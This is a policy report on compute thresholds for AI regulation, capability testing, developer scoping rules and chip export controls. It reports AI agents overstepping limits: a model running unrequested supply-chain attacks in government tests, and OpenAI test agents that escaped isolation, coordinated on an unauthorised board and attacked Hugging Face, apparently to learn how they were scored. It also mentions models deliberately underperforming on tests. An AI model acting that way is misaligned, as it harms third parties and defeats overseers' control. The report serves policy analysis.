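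In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler are unsure whether compute thresholds make sense in biology. The link between compute and performance is best supported for general models. It is poorly studied for specialised biological tools, whose abilities depend much more on data quality. These tools also need about 100 times less compute than general models, so a threshold low enough to catch them would apply to many developers. Heim and Koessler see a better case for thresholds on language models trained on biological sequences, though research on how those models scale is also scarce.

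The order is no longer in force, and neither the EU nor California has an equivalent biological threshold. A general compute threshold could fill this gap only if legislators lowered it so far that it also covered thousands of ordinary models. A screen for dangerous biological tools would have to use a more direct measure of danger, such as the specialised benchmarks Hooker recommends.

### Cyber abilities and developers' own thresholds

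Cyber abilities have appeared in general-purpose models whose developers keep the training compute secret. In April 2026, Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, which can find highly complicated software flaws and work out how to exploit them. Anthropic says the model has found thousands of flaws (SiliconANGLE, 2026), but has not published the model's training compute.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, examined a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a simulated network, with OpenAI's filters against cyber misuse switched off. According to The Next Web's September 2026 article *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs. Such an attack reaches its victims through software or services they rely on. Nobody had asked for the attack, and the targets were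 outside the scope of the task. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3% of runs.

Those results reflect what a model tends to do as well as what it can do. A model could be capable of such an attack and still stay within its instructions. Nobody outside OpenAI can relate the nearly fivefold difference to compute, because the company has not disclosed the total for either model. The best public clue to Astra's compute is still the size of its training cluster, which could have performed about 7.8 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days.

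On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI classified Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety framework. The 2025 version of that framework reserved this level for models that can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

Developers' own safety thresholds offer a rough test of whether compute tracks danger. The table combines announcements by OpenAI and Anthropic with compute estimates from Epoch AI:

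| Model | Safety threshold | Basis | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Precaution | Above 10^26 (speculative, possibly as low as 5 × 10^25) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | OpenAI's "High" level, biology and chemistry | Precaution | 6.6 × 10^25 (speculative) |
| GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | OpenAI's "High" level, cyber | Precaution | Undisclosed |
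| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | OpenAI's "Critical" level, cyber | OpenAI's designation | Undisclosed |

"Precaution" means the developer applied the safeguards without establishing that the model had the dangerous ability. The table therefore reflects companies' caution as well as their models' abilities.

If the estimate of GPT-5's training compute has Epoch's widest interval, a factor of 31 either way, there is about an 82% chance that GPT-5 exceeded the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP and about a 42% chance that it exceeded 10^26. A US-style threshold of 10^26 could therefore easily have missed GPT-5, which its developer treated as a possible biological risk.

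OpenAI rated GPT-4.5 "medium" for chemical and biological risk in February 2025. Six months later it treated GPT-5 as "High", although Epoch thinks GPT-5 very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI revised its framework between the two ratings, so they are not strictly comparable, but the higher rating probably came more from better training methods than from scale.

The table can't show how many small models would cross the same thresholds, because companies apply these frameworks mainly to their most advanced models, and a university or startup may not have one. A researcher who used the table to test whether compute predicts crossing a threshold would have two speculative compute figures and no proper comparison group.

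### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing in a cyber evaluation attacked Hugging Face's real systems. Agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks by using software tools. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

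The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its agents had likely carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. The outcome depended on the agents' abilities, but also on their access to the outside world, how many were running and how closely people were watching them.

None of those conditions changes a model's training total. The total is the same whether its developer runs one agent on a disconnected computer or a thousand with internet access. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent starts an unauthorised attack in one run out of 1,000. The chance that at least one of 1,200 independent agents does so is

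1 − 0.999^1200 ≈ 70%

The real agents could communicate, so they were not independent. One agent's discovery could spread to hundreds of others, and this calculation leaves that out.

A threshold below 10^26, which Anthropic favours, might have covered the underlying model, but a regulator would still have needed to ask how OpenAI isolated its tests. Hooker anticipated the general problem in 2024, when she wrote that risk is a property of the whole system in which a model operates, and that no rule specified how to treat agents that use tools or interact with each other.

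Some later commitments address these conditions directly. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported on 3 December that six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had set dates to carry out a voluntary accord with the White House. They agreed to announce a process for internal controls that prevent models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways, and to hire external auditors to monitor model safety, both by the end of the month. A compute threshold could still help decide which companies have such duties, since a developer able to train a very large model can usually afford to run many copies of it.

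### Choosing models by a classified test

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, covers models based on what they can do and contains no compute threshold. Section 3 instructs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA to develop a classified benchmarking process for advanced cyber abilities. The process also sets the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials.

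Developers take part voluntarily. They can ask the government whether a model under development qualifies, and can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. In an earlier draft, the period was up to 90 days, according to a Politico report cited by SiliconANGLE. The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or approval for new models.

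With this approach, officials don't have to infer performance from compute, and they avoid much of the guesswork in inferring a specific ability from performance. If the tests are good, the approach includes small models with exceptional hacking skills and excludes large, harmless ones. Officials still have to judge whether the ability will lead to harm, and a cyber benchmark doesn't measure dangerous abilities in biology.

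Testing also happens later than a compute count, because the government needs at least a partly trained model to test. By then someone could already steal the model, and the developer may be using it internally. The evaluation can itself be dangerous, as it was for Hugging Face. Testing intermediate versions would give earlier warning, but later training could add abilities those versions lacked.

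The results also depend on how well the testers draw out a model's abilities. *Training Compute Thresholds* warns that small changes in the wording of a task can greatly change a score, that it is hard to prove that a model lacks an ability, and that a developer, or the model itself, could deliberately underperform.

Even an honestly run test can miss a rare behaviour. Ten independent runs would show no attack about 52% of the time at GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of 6.3%, and 3% of the time at Astra's rate of 29.2%. The UK testers also tested with the filters off, and might have recorded lower rates with them on. A test for selecting models has to specify such conditions, or two competent teams could classify the same model differently.

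Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, explains that classifying the benchmark stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. It also makes it harder for developers to tune their models to the test. But smaller companies and outside researchers can't find out what the threshold is or whether officials apply it consistently. The order doesn't require even an unclassified summary for Congress.

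The secrecy extends beyond the test questions. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the administration met its 1 August deadline for the framework but would not disclose its contents or when companies would use it. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, listed the models it covers among the open questions. The dispute had already led to a lawsuit against federal agencies, which Hale (2026) reported in September in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*.

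Everything known about the vetting's coverage comes from press reports. People told Politico that the vetting would apply only to top-tier products from US developers, as reported in Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*. ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba* (2026) reports that the White House also told developers it would exclude open-weight models. Kimi K2.5 is Chinese and open-weight, so it would be excluded on both counts, whatever its hacking ability. Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said in August that the agency wanted access to all models, but he did not name the companies taking part, according to DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026).

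The arrangement may also be less voluntary than the order suggests. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* (De Mooy, 2026) describes a process that relied on government pressure. In the two months after the order, an export control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days, and OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 for two weeks. If companies feel unable to refuse, the arrangement is close to a licensing system without published criteria.

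Critics have proposed remedies that would leave the test classified. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. It recommends that federally funded research centres, which already have secure facilities and don't depend on money from AI developers, assess the evaluation standards. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

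De Mooy proposes a public screen based on compute or capability, alongside the classified tests. She cites export controls, where officials published limits on encryption strength and chip performance but kept their assessment methods secret. With a compute screen, a developer would know before training whether to expect a review, and officials would then use the classified test to decide whether the model needed special handling. Officials would also need the power to test models below the screen, because a small model with strong hacking skills would otherwise go untested.

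## Setting a threshold and keeping it current

By late 2026, the American debate over compute thresholds had narrowed to a choice between 10^26 FLOP, which California's law and most other proposals use, and 10^25 FLOP, which Anthropic wants Congress to use. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that US and international frameworks have converged on how to govern AI but still differ on how large a model must be before they cover it.

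A legislature can set a training compute threshold in five steps. It names the models that the rule must cover, estimates their training compute with a margin of error, and counts the other models that would also exceed the threshold. It then adds a second criterion to exclude developers the rule isn't meant to cover, and sets a date to review the threshold.

### Naming the models and allowing for error

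Suppose legislators want to require testing of models that could seriously help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Because they can't list future models, they can pick existing ones that the rule should have covered and check how well each threshold would have identified them.

| Model | Evidence about training compute | Above 10^26? | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's cluster could perform 10^26 FLOP in 12 days | Very likely | Almost certainly |
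| GPT-5 | Estimate of 6.6 × 10^25 (speculative) | 42% chance | 82% chance |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | Anthropic's statement that they took less than 10^26 | No | Unknown |
| Kimi K2.5 | Estimate of 5.8 × 10^24 | Almost certainly not | 21% chance |

The percentages assume 90% intervals of a factor of 31 either way for GPT-5 and a factor of 3 for Kimi K2.5.

If legislators are worried only about models like Astra, both thresholds cover them and 10^26 burdens fewer firms. If they are also worried about GPT-5 or the recent Claude models, 10^26 is a poor choice. Kimi K2.5 would probably fall below both thresholds, but it is on the list only because of its general benchmark scores, which are weak evidence of a dangerous ability. The case for including GPT-5 is stronger, because OpenAI itself applied extra biological safeguards to it.

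The larger the margin of error, the further below the estimate the threshold has to be. To be 95% sure of covering GPT-5, a legislature would have to divide the estimate by the full factor of 31, setting the threshold at about 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. That is lower than the training compute of DeepSeek-V3, so the rule would also cover many models trained with less compute than GPT-5. If OpenAI had reported the same figure to a regulator, accurate to within 30%, the true total would be at least 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP and the threshold could be 22 times higher. Confidential reporting would therefore spare many small developers from a rule aimed at large ones.

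### Counting the other models

On Epoch AI's list from mid-2025, lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would have multiplied the number of covered models by between three and 11. Kumar and Manning's forecasts imply that by the end of 2028 the lower threshold would cover only about twice as many models as the higher one. The lower threshold therefore adds the most models, in relative terms, in the first years of a law.

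These totals include models that their developers have since replaced. They also count each model separately, although much of the cost arises only once per developer. A company that releases six models a year still writes one safety framework and hires one team to run it. For most duties, a legislature learns more by counting the firms the rule would cover for the first time.

### Anthropic's proposal

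If the compute threshold were lowered, many of the newly covered firms would be small, and a second criterion could help exempt them. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes duties for developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

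A covered developer would have to test for catastrophic risks, publish the results and hire independent evaluators. Every six months, it would also have to report on the risks of all models it offers to outsiders, whatever their size, and of any much riskier model it uses internally. The report would therefore include a small model distilled from a large one if the same company made both. SB 53 could exclude the same small model because its own training compute is low.

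Some invented firms show how the proposal differs from the alternatives:

| Firm | A bare 10^25 line | SB 53 | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up: 2 × 10^25 FLOP, $60 million revenue, $200 million on AI research | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Efficient large developer: 6 × 10^25 FLOP, $5 billion revenue | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Laboratory without sales: 2 × 10^26 FLOP, $2 billion on AI research | Covered | Lighter duties | Covered |
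| Laboratory with few sales: 2 × 10^26 FLOP, $100 million revenue, $800 million on AI research | Covered | Lighter duties | Not covered |

Anthropic's lower compute figure makes the biggest difference for the efficient large developer, a description that fits Anthropic. The last firm would have to produce a short transparency report and incident reports under California's SB 53, but nothing under Anthropic's framework, even though it trains larger models than the efficient developer. SB 53 also adds affiliates' revenue to the developer's, while Anthropic's scope provisions don't mention affiliates, so a parent company could avoid the framework by training models in a subsidiary with no revenue and a budget just under $1 billion.

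### Sacks's objection

On 30 November 2026, David Sacks objected that a threshold of 10^25 would burden smaller developers, arguing that richer companies could absorb the costs more easily. EconoTimes reports his remarks without mentioning the revenue and spending test.

Sacks has a good case against a threshold based on compute alone, because a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $17.5 million in rented chips, which a well-funded start-up can afford. But Anthropic's proposal, as written in June, exempts most of the firms he says he wants to protect. A company would have to buy 57 such runs in a year to spend $1 billion, and a developer that spends that much, or earns over half a billion dollars a year from AI, is not small in the usual sense.

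The objection is still partly right. Because compliance costs are partly fixed, they take the largest share of revenue from firms just above the revenue threshold. A hypothetical cost of $10 million a year would be 2% of revenue for a developer earning $500 million, but 0.02% for one earning $50 billion. A fast-growing firm also takes on every duty at once when it crosses the threshold. Small companies that build products on a large developer's model might also face higher prices or later releases. A legislature could reduce the first two problems by phasing in the duties, as the tiers in the House's FRONTIER Act partly do.

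California's legislators had already dealt with a similar complaint. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) and its earlier analysis of the bill, committee members added a $100 million revenue test in July 2025 to spare start-ups, and legislators raised it to $500 million that September in response to opponents. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, still opposed the bill.

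The objection would apply fully again if Anthropic dropped the second test, and it is unclear whether it has. The company has since shared a draft federal bill with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary, attributes the revenue and spending test to the June framework but refers only to "covered developers" when describing the bill. Sacks was responding to a call from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for federal legislation. EconoTimes reports the dangers Amodei listed, but not which developers his proposal would cover.

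Both sides have interests in the outcome. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and fixed compliance costs could hold back cheaper competitors. Its framework would also have developers report "distillation attacks", in which outsiders train a model on another company's outputs without permission. That would protect both security and Anthropic's revenue. But Anthropic would be subject to its own rule and expects the lower threshold to affect it more than most of its competitors. Sacks co-founded Craft Ventures, a venture capital firm that invests in start-ups, and advised a president who has resisted new AI rules. He has also argued that smaller, focused models can put pressure on closed-model companies through lower prices and faster responses. These interests are a reason to check each side's claims against the text of a bill, but they don't show whether 10^25 is the right threshold.

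### Other ways to draw the line

The main alternatives to a fixed number need different data and go wrong in different ways.

| Design | Data it needs | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed compute threshold | The developer's own count | Better methods bring dangerous abilities below it |
| Threshold relative to the largest run | Everyone's largest runs | One secret or unusual run moves the line for all |
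| Threshold on the developer's spending or revenue | Audited accounts | Misses capable models from small or subsidised teams |
| Designation by an official | Test results, user numbers, access to models | Slow, and open to political pressure |

Under a relative rule, the threshold might be a tenth of the largest training run so far. This keeps the regulator's workload steady and focuses regulation on the developers most likely to reach new abilities first. If the largest run is Grok 4, at an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold is 5 × 10^25 and GPT-5 is probably just above it. But if another company then trains a model with 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, the threshold rises to 2.5 × 10^26. A new model like GPT-5 would then be exempt, although it would be just as dangerous as when the threshold was lower.

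If training compute at the frontier keeps growing fivefold a year and the compute needed for a fixed ability keeps falling by a factor of three, the ratio of the relative threshold to the compute needed will grow 15-fold each year. A relative threshold is therefore suited to monitoring the leading developers, but badly suited to a danger that begins at a fixed level of ability.

It also leaves developers unsure where the threshold is. The interval around the Grok 4 estimate extends by a factor of 31 in each direction, so a tenth of that run could be anywhere from 1.6 × 10^24 to 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP. To fix this, a regulator would have to collect developers' confidential compute totals and publish one number each year, which would apply until the next was published.

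In 2025, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan made the best-known case for regulating the developer, arguing that the law should attach duties to the large companies that build frontier AI instead of to individual models. Much of what can go wrong depends on how well a company protects its models from theft, what it does with them before release, and how it isolates its tests. Those conditions mattered when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Regulating the company also avoids having to decide whether a distilled or merged model counts as a new one. Ball has since joined OpenAI, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report on carrying out SB 53 that he advised on.

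Company accounts are better data than outside estimates of compute, and auditors already check them. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in one quarter of 2026, which puts it far above a $1 billion threshold even if only a tenth of that went to research. But a firm near the threshold can stay under it by reclassifying AI research as product engineering. Total revenue is harder to relabel, but a revenue threshold also covers companies whose sales have nothing to do with AI.

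Legislators can add more criteria, but each has its own problems. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot initiative, lists a valuation above $10 billion, $1 billion in capital raised for AI, 500 employees in AI work, research spending, revenue, and a compute threshold of 10^26 operations. A company's valuation can double in one funding round with no change in its models' capabilities, and a developer can keep its headcount below 500 by using contractors.

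Spending tests fail most seriously when a dangerous model is cheap to make. A small team that distils a leading model, or trains a specialised biological one, may never spend $100 million. Only designation can cover such a model without also covering every other small developer. But the official who designates a model needs evidence from the model itself, and outside testers don't always get enough access to provide it. eWeek's *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms'* reports that METR had only "limited access" to information about OpenAI's o3 model, which METR said made its evaluation results hard to interpret fully.

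These designs work better together. With a compute threshold, developers can know in advance that they may have duties. A spending test can exempt small firms from the expensive duties, and an official can designate an exceptional model that both would miss. Anthropic's framework includes the first two. It also suggests that a capability threshold may make sense later, as the compute needed to train dangerous models falls.

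### Choosing the review date

To keep catching a dangerous ability until the next review, the legislature has to start from the compute that the ability will need by then. That is today's requirement divided by g^t, where g is the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency and t is the number of years until the new number takes effect. If the ability takes at least 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP today, the starting threshold would be:

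| Years until the next change | g = 3 | g = 6 | g = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 7.7 × 10^24 | 2.9 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 5.1 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^24 | 1.8 × 10^23 |
| 5 | 1.9 × 10^23 | 5.9 × 10^21 | 4.4 × 10^19 |

The five-year row is unusable because its figures would cover academic projects and nobody knows whether the higher rates can last five years. If the threshold is updated every year, the uncertainty about g still leaves a range that a legislature can work with, and that range includes 10^25. Frequent review is therefore more useful than a better forecast of efficiency.

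A law can also require an early review when the evidence changes. One sensible trigger is a model below the threshold matching covered models on a test for a dangerous ability. General capability scores would be easier to obtain but noisier. Based on those scores, Kimi K2.5 would have prompted a review of either threshold in January 2026.

### Who may change the number

The delay t depends on how long it takes to act on a review, so the power to amend the threshold matters as much as the review.

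| Instrument | Who can change the threshold | Check on the change |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Parliament or the Council can object |
| California SB 53 | State legislature, on a department's yearly advice | Full legislative process |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Congress | A joint resolution |
| Proposed California initiative | A commission, by regulation | Rules for state agencies |
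| Anthropic's framework | Not settled; an agency reviews the criteria yearly | Procedural, judicial and structural safeguards |

The European Commission has the most flexible of these powers. Article 51 of the AI Act lets it amend the 10^25 threshold to keep up with better algorithms and hardware, using a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that doesn't require reopening the law. A delegated act takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, objects within three months. Either can extend that period by three months. Annex XIII lists the criteria for designating models below the threshold, including the number of parameters, the quality and size of the dataset, the results of capability tests and the number of users. The annex presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in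 the EU can use it. The Commission can also update these criteria by delegated act.

Earlier versions of California's SB 53 would have given the attorney general a comparable power to change the definition of a covered developer by regulation. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators removed that power in response to opponents' concerns and instead told the Department of Technology to recommend changes each year. The department's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, first due by 1 January 2027, must advise on whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer.

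The Legislature would then have to pass a bill. The podcast host Rob Wiblin explains in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that, by default, a law passed in 2027 would not take effect until January 2028. By then the threshold would be at least a year out of date. An urgency measure would be faster because it takes effect on signature, but it needs a two-thirds majority in both houses. A bill passed in a special session would also be faster. It needs only a simple majority and takes effect about three months after the session ends.

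Updates would be even slower under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill in the US Senate, because changing its definition would take a joint resolution, which both chambers must pass and the president can veto. This protects developers from an agency that steadily expands its own authority, but it makes a fixed number very hard to correct.

Ziosi and colleagues describe an evidence dilemma in which governments that act early may entrench bad policies, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious risks. To address both risks, a legislature could let an agency move the threshold once a year between 10^25 and 10^26, provided the agency publishes its reasons and developers can appeal. Any move outside that range would need a vote of the legislature. The agency could then respond to better methods within months, and developers training below 10^25 would face no new duties without such a vote.

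### What California's November report changes

The most detailed plan for changing SB 53 is *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which Governor Newsom released on 18 November 2026. California's Government Operations Agency wrote it with advice from the state's emergency services office and four outside experts.

Sam McCandlish of Anthropic has blamed the 10^26 threshold for leaving the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Neither the Governor of California's announcement of the report nor the accounts by Wiblin and CalMatters mention the threshold. They describe a different gap in the law's definition of an incident. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the OpenAI attack, and that the law's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, considers this a mistake. *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety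 plans* (Jefferson Public Radio, 2026) says the law sets a high bar for the incidents that developers must report.

The bill's history supports that explanation. Legislators narrowed several categories of critical incident to cases of actual harm, so a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The OpenAI agents were taking part in a cyber evaluation, so lawyers could dispute whether the exclusion for tests applied.

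Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would therefore probably not have been enough. Anthropic's framework has a lower compute threshold, but it also limits reportable losses of control to those that cause death or injury. The compute threshold may also have excluded the OpenAI models, but outsiders can't tell without the models' training totals. The changes in the November report would broaden the definition to include any loss of control, whether or not it hurt anyone, and give developers two days instead of 15 to report most incidents.

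The scope of the new rules is less clear. The governor's announcement refers to baseline standards for "all AI companies", while Wiblin says they would apply to every large frontier company. If the announcement is accurate, a start-up training models with far less than 10^25 FLOP would have to meet state safety standards, and Sacks's objection would apply much more strongly to California's rules than to Anthropic's framework. Legislators will have to settle the scope when they draft a bill.

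The report also recommends that companies tell the state every quarter how they divide their computing power, including the share that goes to AI systems doing AI research. This doesn't depend on a training threshold. The state could cap that share if it judged the risk unacceptable. Wiblin warns that the law would need a definition of AI research that companies can't evade by relabelling the work. A cap on the share also wouldn't limit the amount of compute used for automated research. A company that had to cut the share from 20% to 10% could return to the original amount by doubling its total compute.

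None of these recommendations is law. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers, but Wiblin notes that Becerra's statement welcoming the report left out the cap.

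## Using chips, data centres and power to check or limit training

California's November report would have companies tell the state how they divide their computing power. Without that information, outsiders can often tell that a company has the hardware for a large training run, but rarely whether it has done one.

### What a count of chips can establish

An H100 that runs for 90 days at 35% utilisation performs about 2.7 × 10^21 FLOP. For 100,000 of them, the hardware formula gives

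100,000 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.35 × (90 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP

The same arithmetic gives the size of the cluster a developer needs for a particular run. The last column assumes 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other losses.

| Training compute | H100s needed for 90 days | H100s needed for a year | Power for the 90-day cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 37,000 | 9,200 | 52 MW |
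| 10^25 FLOP | 3,700 | 920 | 5 MW |
| 10^24 FLOP | 370 | 92 | 0.5 MW |
| 10^22 FLOP | 4 | 1 | 5 kW |

A 52-megawatt site is a large industrial customer of its power company. But the 370 chips needed to reach 10^24 FLOP fit in about 46 servers, which an ordinary commercial building could hold. A developer willing to wait a year would need only a quarter of those chips.

A chip count is most useful for showing that a firm could not have carried out a training run of a given size. A firm with 6,000 H100s could not have performed 10^26 operations in 90 days, even if every chip had run continuously at its full 8-bit speed. An analyst who wants to be certain has to assume that peak speed, which rules out only clusters below about 6,500 chips. Assuming 35% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic would wrongly rule out every cluster below 37,000. The count also has to include all the sites that the firm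 can link together, because a model can be trained across several clusters, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5.

A large chip count proves much less, because the same chips can be used in different ways. In 90 days, 100,000 H100s could complete one training run of 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP or 27 runs of 10^25 FLOP each. At the same utilisation, they could instead generate about 1.3 quadrillion tokens for users with a model of 100 billion active parameters. The data centre would look the same in each case, and its electricity use might be similar.

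### How well outsiders know the hardware

The broadest public study of large clusters is *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Konstantin Pilz, James Sanders and colleagues. The study uses public information on 500 systems built or announced between 2019 and 2025. The computing speed of the leading systems doubled every nine months, while their power needs and hardware cost doubled every year. The largest in March 2025 was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 chips, about $7 billion of hardware and a power demand of 300 megawatts. The United States had about 75% of the computing power in the dataset and China about 15%.

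Pilz, Sanders and colleagues estimate that their dataset covers only 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. The growth rates can still be right if the missing systems resemble the recorded ones. National shares are less reliable. If the dataset covered 10% of the capacity in China and 20% everywhere else, China's true share would be 26% instead of the recorded 15%. Owners who hide their clusters, the ones a regulator most wants to find, also distort the data.

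Epoch AI tracks fewer sites in more detail. Its analysts use satellite images to follow construction and identify cooling equipment, which indicates how much heat the chips can produce and so how much power they can draw. They combine the images with permits and company announcements. In September 2026, Epoch ranked Colossus 2 as the largest operating AI data centre, at about 946 megawatts.

Converting power into computing speed adds another error. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, 946 megawatts would supply about 676,000 H100s. Epoch estimates that the site has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, because its newer chips perform more operations per watt. An analyst who knew the site's power but assumed it used H100s would underestimate its computing power by a factor of 2.2. Permits and cooling equipment can also show planned capacity long before the owner installs the chips.

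These methods suit sites that draw hundreds of megawatts. They could help a regulator list the companies that should be reporting training runs above 10^26 FLOP, or question a firm that claims to have no large cluster. They are of little use for enforcing a limit of 10^24 FLOP.

### How developers divide their chips

To estimate a training run's compute from a chip count, an analyst has to know what share of the chips the run used. Public figures for that share are poor. EA Crux Project's *Compute (AI Capabilities)*, a secondary source, credits Epoch AI with estimating that OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute, $1.8 billion on inference and $1 billion on research compute in 2024. The categories don't match those in Epoch's other estimate, which puts OpenAI's research compute that year at about $5 billion, apparently including training. Both estimates suggest that serving users took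 well under half of OpenAI's compute spending.

The $5.8 billion training figure in the breakdown covers many runs. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, so it probably did much of that model's training in 2024. Renting enough H100s to train it, at $4 per GPU-hour and 40% utilisation, would have cost about $180 million if Epoch's estimate of 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP is right, or about $590 million if OpenAI used ten times as much compute as for GPT-4. Those sums are 3% and 10% of the training figure. An analyst who assumed that the whole year's training compute went into GPT-4.5 would therefore overestimate the model's compute by a factor of 10 to 30.

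The shares also change without any visible change to the site, and only the operator's records show the difference. For example, a company can move chips from inference to training overnight when demand is low, or stop a large run and use the chips for experiments.

### Export controls as a limit on hardware

Export controls limit how many advanced chips a country or company can obtain, but don't restrict how the owner uses them. A government can therefore apply these controls without knowing anything about individual training runs. The United States has applied such controls to China since October 2022, mainly through the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS).

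In January 2025, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended chip export licensing worldwide. According to Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025), the rule placed countries in three groups. Buyers in the United States and 18 allied countries could buy unlimited quantities of chips. BIS would apply a presumption of denial to licences for China and other arms-embargoed countries. Every other country would receive a default allocation of 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP).

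TPP is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832 with either 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, because halving the bits doubles the speed. This avoids the dispute over number formats that complicates FLOP counts. The default allocation was worth about 50,000 H100s. Used together for 90 days at 35% utilisation, they would perform 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, so a country's entire allocation could have supplied roughly one cluster able to pass the Californian threshold in a normal training period.

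The rule also controlled the parameters of finished models. Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025) explains that exporting a closed model trained with 10^26 operations or more would have required a licence.

After protests from industry and allied governments, BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS did not formally withdraw the rule until 19 November 2026, when a replacement aimed mainly at rented chips took effect.

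### Renting chips from abroad

Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the best chips, but many concluded they could rent them abroad. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips in the early 2020s, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Under the November rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a foreign data centre providing more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China, Macau or 21 other arms-embargoed countries. Companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of these countries also count.

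That limit equals about 758 H100s, which would perform 2 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days, a fifth of the EU threshold of 10^25. But the limit applies only to the chips' total speed, and a customer may use them for longer. A customer just below the limit could repeat DeepSeek-V3's training in about five months, or reach the EU threshold in about 15.

BIS counts linked data centres together, even if their only links are digital, so splitting one training run across several sites should not avoid the limit. Separate experiments do not need these links, so a company might run them at several unconnected sites that each stay below 12 million TPP. The rule therefore restricts large training runs more tightly than research. It applies to exported chips, so it does not cover data centres inside the United States.

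To show they did not know of a forbidden use, suppliers must collect evidence of how the data centre checks its customers and who owns those customers. If the data centre can't or won't provide it, the supplier has to resolve the doubt before selling. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that data centres already serving covered companies above the limit have 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

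Sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too. Suppliers don't need one when the end user or its ultimate parent is based in the United States, provided they report each sale monthly, listing the buyer, destination, product, TPP and quantity. BIS could use these reports to build a more accurate record of chips in those countries than any outsider has, but the record would cover only deliveries under this exemption.

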